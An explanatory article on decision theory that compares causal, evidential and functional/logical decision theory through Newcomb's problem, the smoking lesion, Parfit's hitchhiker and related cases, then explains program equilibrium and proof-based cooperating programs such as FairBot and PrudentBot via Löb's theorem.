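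If the argument by cases is sound, the many people who reject it are making a mistake that needs explaining. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found that some people defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they know the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperate when they don't know it. In 1992 they also gave 40 people a small Newcomb problem, with a fictitious computer program as the predictor, and 65% took one box. They suggested that people who face uncertainty fall into "quasi-magical thinking", acting as if they could influence something that has already happened. Neal accepts this explanation but points out that the prize was worth only about a dollar and that people spent little time on the choice. These results also don't show that one-boxers are confused, since a careful follower of EDT would behave the same way.

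### A rational act and a useful disposition

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosopher Schwarz writes that decision theorists have long accepted that a person can be better off being irrational. For example, a man known to be too proud to pay blackmail receives fewer blackmail letters. It doesn't follow that someone who has already received a letter would be wrong to pay. Causal decision theorists separate the question of what to do now from that of what sort of person it would be useful to be.

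Causal decision theorists can agree with one-boxers that a person who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor has good reason to cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the predictor may detect it and fill the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of CDT on which it is rational to cultivate this disposition but irrational to act on it later. Someone who arrives without the disposition may have prepared badly, but according to CDT she should choose based on the situation she is now in, which means taking both boxes.

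Schwarz compares the question about dispositions to one that an engineer might ask when designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. The engineer's answer would depend on the world the agent will live in. If somebody in that world punished agents who follow functional decision theory (FDT), the engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent. The engineer could also leave the decision rule alone and change what the agent wants.

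Schwarz illustrates this with a woman and her clone who have been arrested. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. But suppose she minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, and so adds the two sentences together. If the clone stays silent, staying silent leads to two years in total and confessing leads to ten. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. She now has a causal reason to stay silent and no reason to confess.

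Schwarz would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others, and he thinks something like this happened in human evolution. He concedes that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but says such situations practically never arise. His proposal explains how cooperative agents could exist without a new decision theory, but it doesn't help a selfish agent decide whether to cooperate with her clone.

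### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

Preparing for a choice is an act with consequences, so a CDT agent can evaluate it like any other act. That is why the agent in the earlier example hired an armed guard before the prediction and paid to get rid of him afterward. With a 99% accurate predictor, the guard raised the agent's expected winnings by $979,000. Before the prediction, the agent should be willing to pay up to that much for any precommitment to take one box, such as a contract with a large enough penalty for taking both.

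An agent that could rewrite its own decision rule would not need a guard. Suppose a CDT agent can do this once, at noon on Monday. It compares the possible new rules by what installing each would cause. One predictor, who is 99% accurate, will read its code on Tuesday and then fill her box or leave it empty. Another read its code on Sunday and has already filled her box or left it empty. The agent will choose from both pairs of boxes on Wednesday.

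Adopting a rule of taking one box from Tuesday's predictor would cause her to expect one-boxing, so the rule would be worth $979,000 to the agent. The same rule for Sunday's predictor would cost the agent $1,000, because it could not affect what she has already done. The CDT agent therefore rewrites itself to take one box if the rewriting could have influenced the prediction and both boxes if it could not. It does so even if Sunday's predictor is just as accurate as Tuesday's and foresaw the whole plan.

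The new rule depends on causes and not strictly on dates. If a third predictor makes her forecast on Tuesday but uses a copy of the code saved on Sunday, the agent takes both of her boxes too. Likewise, two copies of the agent that separated on Sunday would each rewrite themselves on Monday to defect against the other, because neither one's rewriting causes the other's. If somebody duplicated one of them on Tuesday, that pair would cooperate, because both would have inherited a rule that the agent chose partly for its effect on them.

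So a selfish CDT agent that expects to meet predictors will stop being a CDT agent if it can. On Wednesday it leaves behind $1,000 that CDT recommends taking. Critics find it odd that a theory of rational choice would recommend its own replacement, and odder that the replacement treats two equally good predictors differently because of when the agent edited itself. A causal decision theorist can answer that the agent could first influence others' predictions about it at noon on Monday, and that it used this influence as well as it could.

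### Newcomb's problem without a mysterious predictor

Neal, a statistician, suspects that people are drawn to taking one box because they have no idea how the predictor makes her predictions. He therefore describes a predictor who could exist today. She sorts people into categories using ordinary facts such as where they were born, how tall they are and whether they have taken a philosophy course. To learn how people in each category choose, she runs fake trials in which she convinces a sample of people that they are facing a real predictor of a certain accuracy. If the results show that she could not achieve that accuracy, she tries again with a lower figure, until she can achieve the accuracy she claims.

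In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which only 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor always predicts the majority choice in each category, she is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, she predicts one-boxing for everybody in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger. She is then right 77% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, which is far above the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT start to disagree.

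Nobody has carried this out, and Neal doubts that anybody will, since it would be expensive and involve a lot of lying. There is a little evidence that it could work. Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule, based on their 40 participants' earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

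The participants must also not know too much. Suppose the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. If she is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and under EDT she should then take both. Neal shows that the problem still arises if participants don't know which category they are in, or have no reason to think that one category differs from another. In other cases, a participant should adjust the advertised accuracy. Suppose there are two categories and the advertised accuracy is 70%. Someone who knows that she is in the category containing only 20% of people, and has no idea how either category tends to choose, should think the prediction is about 63% likely to be correct.

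Neal then tries to persuade one-boxers to two-box in steps, beginning with the smoking lesion. In his version, everyone has the same desire to smoke, and the lesion affects which decision rule people use. The agent therefore can't tell from her cravings whether she has the lesion, so the tickle defence is unavailable and EDT tells her to abstain. Neal thinks she should still smoke, because abstaining would not affect whether she has the lesion.

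His next step is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes one prediction for everybody. If most people in the population would take one box, she fills the opaque box for every participant, and otherwise she leaves it empty for all of them. Participants learn that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. Suppose a participant starts out thinking the two equally likely and regards herself as typical. If she takes one box, the probability that she belongs to a one-boxing population becomes:

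(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

One-boxing therefore has an expected value of $800,000 under the EDT formula, and two-boxing $201,000. But all participants from the same population find the same amount in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers from their population. Neal concludes that taking one box would be a mistake.

Finally, Neal returns to individual predictions and imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. They differ in what they eat, which church they attend and which books they have read, and a predictor somehow uses such differences to predict people's choices correctly 80% of the time. A participant can't tell which differences matter. But whatever the true explanation is, it will be a common cause of her choice and the prediction, like the lesion, and taking both boxes will pay $1,000 more. He thinks people lose sight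 of this because there are so many possible explanations.

The impersonal problem is Neal's best case for CDT because one-boxing is good news there but, unusually, one-boxers never do better than the two-boxers around them. In the ordinary problem, where the predictor judges each person separately, one-boxers do much better. Someone who thinks this difference matters can accept Neal's verdict on the impersonal problem and still take one box in the town.

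### If the predictor has to simulate you

Neal argues that a predictor could be right about human beings 99.99% of the time only by measuring each participant's brain in great detail and simulating the participant's thoughts. Statistics about categories of people are not accurate enough. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, as Neal assumes, the simulation will be conscious too. It will believe that it is standing in front of two boxes, and neither it nor the real participant will be able to tell whether it is the simulation.

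This undermines the argument from fixed contents. If you are the simulation, the predictor has not filled the box yet, and your decision will cause her to fill it or leave it empty. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the real participant or the simulation, and that either way you want the real participant to get as much as possible. Taking one box loses $1,000 if you are real and gains $1,000,000 if you are simulated. By CDT's own reckoning, the advantage of taking one box is:

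½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

The conclusion depends on caring about the real participant. A simulation that cares only about its own future has nothing to gain from either choice, since the predictor will presumably switch it off regardless. If you cared only about your own future, you would therefore choose as if you were real, and under CDT you would take both boxes. Neal acknowledges this but thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the real participant has almost exactly your thoughts and may well be you.

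The argument requires only a little concern for the real participant. If you value a dollar for her at *c* dollars when you are the simulation, one-boxing is better whenever ½ × *c* × $1,000,000 exceeds ½ × $1,000, that is, when *c* is above 0.001.

The assumption that the simulation is conscious is harder to drop. Neal says that if the simulation had no experiences, you would know you were not it, and you should take both boxes, as you would with a predictor who uses categories. The right choice could therefore differ between two predictors with identical track records if only one of them created a conscious mind to make its prediction. A causal decision theorist can accept that, since the two predictors put you in different causal situations. But CDT then recommends one-boxing only against some very accurate predictors, and for a reason most one-boxers would not give.

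### Cooperating and voting

Neal thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma and voting are more like his impersonal problem than like Newcomb's. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, can each let a $1,000,000 payment go to the other or divert $1,000 to herself. Under EDT, Alice should cooperate if doing so makes her even a tenth of a percentage point more confident that Sue will too. But Sue's choice predicts Alice's no better than it predicts the choice of any other embezzler of the same type. If embezzlers from one population are paired at random, cooperators end up with $1,000 less on average than defectors.

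Cooperators can do better than defectors if there are several groups, some more cooperative than others, and people meet only members of their own group. Neal thinks people should still defect, because nobody can choose her group by cooperating. He suspects that people who find this disturbing have a moral objection to agents as selfish as Alice and Sue. His argument concerns people who share a background, and it is less persuasive for exact copies, who cannot choose differently from each other.

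He likewise concludes that a selfish person should not vote in a large election. To show that following EDT leads to poor decisions about elections, he describes an unusually conscientious liberal voter. She knows that most conscientious people are conservative, and that they tend to decide whether to vote much as she does. If she votes, she learns that more of her opponents are probably voting, so under EDT she should stay at home even if voting is almost no trouble. It does seem strange to avoid voting for that reason. The example is less troubling for LDT, because she would have to consider those conservatives only if their decisions depended on the same algorithm as hers, and a shared temperament would not be enough to establish that.

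## How logical decision theory chooses

Logical decision theory (LDT) treats a decision as the output of an algorithm, a definite procedure that takes in beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. The agent's brain runs this procedure. An exact copy of the agent runs it too, and a predictor who works out in detail what the agent will do runs something close to it. The agent therefore chooses as if it were determining the output in all of these places at once. A shared temperament is too weak a link for LDT, because two people with the same temperament may still reason differently.

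### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the link with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be nearly sure that the other also shows 7336. No signal passes between the calculators, and their circuits may be different, but the displays match because both depend on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, which holds between two events when both depend on the output of the same computation.

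Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators, one built by us and the other by aliens on the far side of the universe. The two would still agree, although they have no designer in common. Calculators on Earth might seem to agree because they share a history of engineering, but that could not explain the agreement here.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever her calculator shows, her note depends on the sum through an ordinary chain of causes. A coincidental match involves no subjunctive dependence. If her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink had she bought a green one.

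The link can also be imperfect, since a cosmic ray might disrupt one of the calculators or a predictor's model of an agent might be crude. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. They draw one arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's move, and another to that move from a random variable that determines whether the opponent copies or reverses the agent's move. The agent can then account for both the connection and the error rate.

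### The formula and its graph

FDT is the best-developed member of the LDT family, and its formula differs from the causal one in a single place. CDT scores an act by Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o). FDT scores it by:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) · U(o)

As before, *a* is an act, *o* is a possible outcome and U(o) is its utility. *P* stands for the agent's probabilities, *x* for what the agent has observed, and *G* for a graph of causal and logical dependencies. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's decision algorithm given those three inputs. The do() operation sets that output to *a* and recomputes everything downstream of it. The agent performs the act with the highest score.

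The algorithm uses a model that contains a variable for the algorithm's own output. This need not be circular, because the agent can name a value before knowing it, just as one can write "the sum of 6288 and 1048" before adding the numbers. In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem which shows that a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the algorithm's output to the agent's act and to the prediction. Another arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box, and the act and the contents both have arrows to the payoff. A CDT agent intervenes on the act, so supposing a different act doesn't change what is in the box. Soares and Levinstein describe an FDT agent as intervening on the algorithm's output instead, which changes both the act and the prediction, and therefore the contents of the box.

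An FDT agent's supposition covers other agents' choices as well as its own. Schwarz points out that the agent considers what would happen if FDT recommended two-boxing, in which case every FDT agent in history would take both boxes.

An FDT agent uses what it observes to choose which variable to intervene on, and it leaves its probabilities unchanged. If it sees a full box, it intervenes on FDT(P, G, full), and if it sees an empty one, on FDT(P, G, empty). A CDT or EDT agent would instead revise its probabilities after seeing the box and then compare its options.

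Arbital gives a more general formula, in which the algorithm's output is a whole policy:

Q(s) = [argmax over π in Π of Σ P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ o) · U(o)] (s)

*Q* is the agent's algorithm and *s* is what its senses report. A policy π assigns an act to every possible report, and Π is the set of available policies. The corner marks turn "Q = π" into a statement, namely that the algorithm's output is the policy π. The triangle ▷ means "supposing this as a matter of logic", so P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ o) is the probability of outcome *o* on the supposition that *Q* outputs π. The instruction "argmax" picks the policy with the highest total. Only then does the final (s) come in: the agent looks up what the winning policy prescribes for the thing it has actually observed. This is what makes the agent updateless. (One can compute ▷ with do() on a graph or by treating the statement as a premise in a proof, but nobody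 has a method that works in general.)

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the policy version but use the simpler one because it is easier to explain. As far as they can tell, the two differ only when several agents are involved. Suppose two copies of an agent wake up, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Each can press a left or right button, and each gets $10 if they press different ones. An agent that considers only its act in the red room has to guess what its algorithm returns in the blue room, and it may have no reason to favour either guess. An agent that chooses a policy can select "left in red, right in blue", which guarantees each copy the $10.

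An updateless agent still uses evidence. Wei Dai gives an example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and before each ball is drawn, a program must state the probability that it will be red. The program aims for a high logarithmic score, which on average rewards honest probabilities. Its best policy is to answer 5/10 for the first ball and then, for the second, 4/9 after a red ball and 5/9 after a white one. An agent that updated in the usual way would give the same answers. The two approaches differ only when somebody else's behaviour depends on what the agent would do after an observation.

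### Newcomb's problem

With a 99% accurate predictor, an FDT agent first sets the output of its algorithm to "one-box". Its act is then to take one box, and the predictor has foreseen this with probability 0.99, so the box is full with probability 0.99:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Next it sets the output to "two-box". The box is now full only if the predictor made a mistake:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

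The agent therefore takes one box. It has observed nothing that bears on the contents, so it needs only the shared node at the top of the graph, not the updateless step. The shared node is also enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy.

A common objection is that an agent that predicts it will one-box is 99% sure that the box is full, so it should take the extra $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this confidence depends on the agent's algorithm returning "one-box". To evaluate taking both boxes, the agent has to set the output to "two-box", and the probability of a full box then falls to 1%.

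Yudkowsky and Soares answer the dominance argument in the same way. Two-boxing is better in each column of the payoff table, but comparing acts within a column means changing the act while holding the prediction fixed. To an FDT agent, this is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If one instead holds fixed the near-certain match between act and prediction, switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off. They conclude that each way of supposing an act has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot settle which theory is right. That seems correct, but it means that their notion of dominance gives a two-boxer no reason to become a one-boxer.

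### The smoking lesion and the termite letter

FDT's arithmetic for one-boxing matches EDT's, so the smoking lesion is a useful check on whether the two theories differ. To apply FDT, one must know how the lesion influences behaviour, and Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that it changes what people want. People with the lesion value smoking at $1,000 and people without it at −$1. The algorithm therefore has two possible inputs and two outputs, and the lesion determines which output controls the agent's body. The agent does not know which set of desires she has.

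Let the probability that she has the lesion be 0.5, and consider the algorithm as it runs with the desires of someone who likes smoking. No arrow runs from its output to the lesion or the cancer. She survives with probability 0.01 if she has the lesion and 0.99 if she does not, and survival is worth $1,000,000. If she lacks the lesion, the other output is in control and she abstains. The two options score as follows:

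Smoke: 0.5 × ($10,000 + $1,000) + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,500

Abstain: 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,000

Smoking has an expected value $500 higher than not smoking, which is the $1,000 pleasure multiplied by the chance that this output is the one in control. Smoking is better for any probability of the lesion above zero. So an FDT agent takes one box and also smokes, a combination that Gibbard and Harper had thought nobody could consistently defend. The agent treats the two cases differently because the graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the algorithm to the prediction, and the graph for the lesion case has no equivalent arrow. Someone who thinks a predictor is no different from a lesion will therefore object to the graph rather than the arithmetic.

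Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking lesion is a bad test because it requires people to be ignorant of their own desires and is unfair to EDT. In a population of EDT agents, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem, and they prefer a case from Soares and Fallenstein's work, in which a homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things holds: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will refuse. The letter explains all this.

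An EDT agent who receives the letter reasons that if she pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000, while if she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000, so she pays. The tickle defence does not change her choice, since she pays even with perfect knowledge of her own motives.

For an FDT agent, the output of the algorithm affects when the letter comes but not whether the house has termites. Suppose the chance of termites is 10%. If her algorithm returns "pay", she gets the letter only when the house is sound, and her expected loss is:

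0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900

If her decision procedure returns "refuse", the letter comes only when she has termites, and she expects to lose 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000. That is $900 less than she would expect to lose with a policy of paying, so she refuses. This case is better evidence than the smoking lesion that FDT differs from EDT, because it doesn't depend on hidden desires.

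A CDT agent also refuses to pay, but he imagines the alternative differently. If he has termites, he thinks that had he paid, the letter would still have come and the termites would still be there, which would mean the perfect predictor had made a mistake. An FDT agent thinks that had he paid, no letter would have come.

### Parfit's hitchhiker and the updateless step

In the hitchhiker case, the relevant output is what the traveller's algorithm returns when she finds herself in the city. One arrow runs from this output to what she does there. Another runs to the driver's judgement of her honesty, and from there to whether she reaches the city at all. If the output is "pay", the driver takes her with probability 0.99, and she then loses $1,000. Otherwise he leaves her behind, which she values at −$1,000,000:

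Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

If the output is "refuse", he sees through her 99% of the time, and 1% of the time she gets a free ride:

Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

She pays. Although she is already in the city when she decides, she reaches this answer by calculating from her position before the rescue. If she had used the same graph but first updated on her safe arrival, her chance of being in the city would be 1 whatever her algorithm returned, because the arrow to the driver's judgement makes no difference once she takes the result of that judgement as given. Paying would then score −$1,000 and refusing $0, so she would keep the money.

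Soares and Fallenstein consider an updateless version of CDT, in which an agent chooses policies but has no shared node. A traveller who follows it can do well if she picks her policy before the driver questions her, because the choice then *causes* her to look honest. She does badly if the driver's information about her predates her choice.

Their example is a second version of the stock-trading system that faces a $100 million demand and a virus that would cost it at least $150 million. The blackmailer now has a copy of the system's original code, and the system can install a patch that would make it refuse to pay. If the system follows CDT, it treats the copy's behaviour as beyond its influence. If it is also sure that the copy would not install the patch, it expects the virus to arrive in any case, and calculates that it will lose $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it.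 It would therefore pay as much as $49 million to keep the patch off. Choosing policies doesn't solve the problem, because the system still treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. An agent with the shared node knows that the copy will reach the same conclusion about the patch, so it installs the patch and the blackmailer leaves it alone.

| Case | Is the shared node needed? | Is the updateless step needed? |
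|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Yes | No |
| Exact copy | Yes | No |
| Smoking lesion | No | No |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Only if the driver's evidence predates her choice of policy | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, predictor already gone | Yes | Yes |
| Blackmail by someone with the original code | Yes | Yes |

Someone who accepts the shared node but rejects the updateless step would, like an EDT agent, take only one box when its contents are hidden and both boxes when the contents are visible, but would still smoke in the lesion case.

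### From timeless to functional decision theory

Logical decision theory combines two ideas with separate origins. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1994 that agents should choose among whole policies. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn independently came up with the idea of varying the algorithm's output instead of the physical act.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) keeps the causal graphs of CDT but makes two changes to them, which are described in LessWrong Wiki's *Timeless decision theory*. It adds nodes for abstract computations, such as a long sum, whose results the agent does not yet know, and it treats the agent's own decision as one of these computations. The theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperating in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it gives the same answer as CDT in Solomon's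 problem, which closely resembles the smoking lesion.

Dai's proposal predates Yudkowsky's paper because Dai was responding to Yudkowsky's earlier online writing, according to the Alignment Forum's *Timeless decision theory*. Dai described an agent as a program that receives an input and must choose an output, and he dropped the step in which the agent updates on the input. In one of his examples, a predictor asks the agent for $100 after a coin has landed heads. The agent pays if returning "give $100" on heads makes it sufficiently more likely that the predictor's forecast was "give $100", even though the agent now gets nothing in return. Yudkowsky then wrote the blog post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, after Dai asked him why he had not mentioned sooner that his theory was mainly about uncertainty over logical facts.

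Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares changed the presentation more than the recommendations. They wrote EDT, CDT and FDT as three versions of one formula that differ only in how the agent supposes an act, so FDT can use Joyce's theorem about consistent preferences as the other two theories do. They also gave subjunctive dependence its name. The version of Soares and Levinstein's paper that the *Journal of Philosophy* published in 2020 states the central assumption that different implementations of one mathematical function have identical results, even in imagined cases, for logical and not causal reasons. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes logical decision theory as a family of theories, which includes FDT and the theories of Dai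 and Yudkowsky.

### Acting as one would have committed to act

Proponents of LDT argue that it makes an agent consistent over time. An LDT agent would pay neither to hire the armed guard nor to send him away. When it faces the boxes, it makes the choice it would have wanted to bind itself to. Yudkowsky and Soares add that binding oneself in advance takes foresight and planning, and can use up resources. Arbital grants that visible commitments would still be useful to LDT agents in real life, because other people may not know what algorithm an agent is running.

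Soares and Fallenstein attribute the changes of mind of the CDT agent, whose preferences stay the same, to how it imagines taking each action. At each moment, the agent treats everything it cannot causally affect as fixed, and more things become fixed in this way as time passes. Before it is copied, it wants both future copies to cooperate, but afterwards each copy treats the other's choice as fixed and wants to defect. An updateless agent always evaluates its policies from the same starting point, so its later self reaches the same conclusion as its earlier one.

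Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept the inconsistency and maintain that it is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve the word "rational" for a procedure that recommends its own continued use. They disagree about whether an agent should choose based on the situation it is now in or the one in which it would have made its plans. Consistency alone doesn't settle this, since an agent that always took the box on the left would also be consistent. But the agent's earlier self would pay to stop its later self from following CDT, and that counts against the theory.

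Yudkowsky and Soares also have not proved that FDT agents would always want to remain FDT agents. They claim only that, as far as they know, this is true in problems where the outcome depends on what agents do and not on which theory they follow. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) examine when agents keep their properties over time and sketch some basic positive results for expected-utility maximisers, using several versions of updateless decision theory.

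Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the idea to one person's repeated decisions. Getting fit would be worth $1,000,000 to her and takes a few dozen visits to the gym, but each visit she skips is worth $1,000. If she follows CDT and believes that today's visit has no effect on later ones, she skips it, and does the same every week. If she follows FDT, she notices that next week's decision will be the same as today's in every relevant way, so she goes. The example probably exaggerates the difference between the theories, because going to the gym tends to build a habit, which gives a CDT agent a causal reason to go as well.

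Proponents also argue that an LDT agent has no reason to avoid information. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but an LDT agent would not. An agent that can look can still choose a policy that ignores what it sees, so its best policy with the observation is at least as good as its best policy without it. This reasoning assumes that looking doesn't itself change how others behave. If a predictor left the box empty for everyone who refused a blindfold, an LDT agent would pay for one too, but to satisfy the predictor rather than to stay ignorant.

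Proponents deny that an LDT agent believes it can change the past. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an FDT agent who knows modern physics agrees that no signal travels from its choice back to the prediction. It takes one box because its act and the prediction depend on the same computation, and it thinks it would be a mistake to imagine one changing without the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that CDT agents also imagine things that cannot happen. Suppose the world is deterministic and the predictor is perfect. A CDT agent who has taken both boxes and found $1,000 will say that if he had taken one, he would have left with nothing. He is imagining a case in which a perfect predictor was wrong. An FDT agent who can see that the box is full and considers taking both imagines that it would have been empty. They conclude that if a deterministic FDT agent cannot control the output of its algorithm,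 a deterministic CDT agent cannot control its physical act either.

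## Programs that read each other's code

LDT still has no general method for working out what would follow from a different output, but exact results exist for one special case, a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. Such a program may be able to prove what its opponent will do. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that cooperate with one another without being copies of each other, and that never cooperate with a program that defects against them. Alternatives to CDT and EDT in Newcomb's problem inspired the work.

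### A game between programmers

The payoffs are the same as in the earlier dilemma between copies. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

Suppose two people each write a program to play a game, and the programs read each other's code before playing. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither person could do better by changing only their own program, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium of the game between the programmers. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004, but its standard example dates from the 1980s, when J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots earn 2 each. If one programmer submitted a different program, the other's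 CliqueBot would defect, and she would earn at most 1.

CliqueBot's cooperation is fragile because a trivial difference in the code ends it. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard's and McAfee's versions would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the notation of mathematical logic.

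A programmer could instead have her program run the opponent's code to see what it does. But if the opponent's program does the same, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, and neither ever makes a move.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot looks for a proof instead. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise it defects. It searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms are enough because one can encode programs and proofs as numbers. If X is the opponent, C is cooperation and "PA ⊢" means "Peano Arithmetic proves", the rule is:

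FairBot(X) = C exactly when PA ⊢ X(FairBot) = C

When two FairBots meet, either outcome looks consistent at first. If both cooperate, each may have proved that the other would. If both defect, perhaps there was no proof to find. A theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955 rules out the second possibility. In plain words, if a formal system can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the sentence itself. With □S for "S is provable", the theorem reads:

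If PA ⊢ (□S → S), then PA ⊢ S

This is surprising because one would expect a trustworthy system to prove "if provable, then true" about every sentence. Since 0 = 1 is false, saying that it is true if provable amounts to saying that it isn't provable, which means that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove this only if it could prove 0 = 1, so PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

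To prove that two FairBots cooperate, let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. Each FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so □A → B and □B → A.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. From these two steps, □(A and B) → (A and B). PA can prove this, because it follows from how the programs work.
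4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

A proof of mutual cooperation therefore exists, and each FairBot finds one and cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show this, in an unpublished draft. The argument does not require the two programs to have the same code, so a FairBot written in BASIC would cooperate with one written in another language.

The four steps above use the definitions of the two programs, and neither program has to run the other. The steps don't require the first FairBot to prove that the second can prove that the first can prove something, and so on without end, which no finite proof could do.

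The search for a proof can also have a limit. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version of FairBot that checks every string of up to *k* characters for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none, so it always reaches a decision. Ten characters are too few to prove even that a program which always defects will defect, but a billion are plenty. Two of these limited FairBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises such programs in Lean 4, software that checks each step of a proof.

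Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two of these programs with enough room for proofs defect against each other, even though the rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. The reasoning is the same as for FairBot, with defection in place of cooperation. If mutual defection is provable, both programs will defect, so by Löb's theorem it is provable.

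### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. It earns 2 in that match and could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake. They use the example of a person with a cold to answer the objection that it is only decent to repay cooperation. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. One can assign payoffs that make this a Prisoner's Dilemma against a virus that always cooperates, but she has no reason to repay the virus by infecting her friends.

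PrudentBot, an improved program, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. It therefore defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates with every program, including DefectBot.

The second test needs slightly stronger axioms than the first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But an inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that PA lacks this proof requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA itself can't prove. PrudentBot therefore runs its second test in PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, and FairBot passes. The first test produces the same loop as the one between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem again leads to cooperation. If PrudentBot used the same axioms for both tests, it would fail to cooperate with its own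 copies.

| Opponent | PrudentBot | Opponent's move | PrudentBot earns | FairBot would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| CooperateBot | Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 2 |
| DefectBot | Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |

PrudentBot has to examine how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this logical type cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it examines only how its opponent treats it. FairBot and CooperateBot would both provably cooperate with such a program, so it couldn't tell them apart.

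CliqueBot, FairBot and PrudentBot are all *unexploitable*, which means that they never cooperate with an opponent that defects against them. For FairBot and PrudentBot, this follows from their rules as long as PA proves only true statements. DefectBot is also unexploitable, simply by always defecting, but it is harder for a program to be unexploitable and still cooperate with others.

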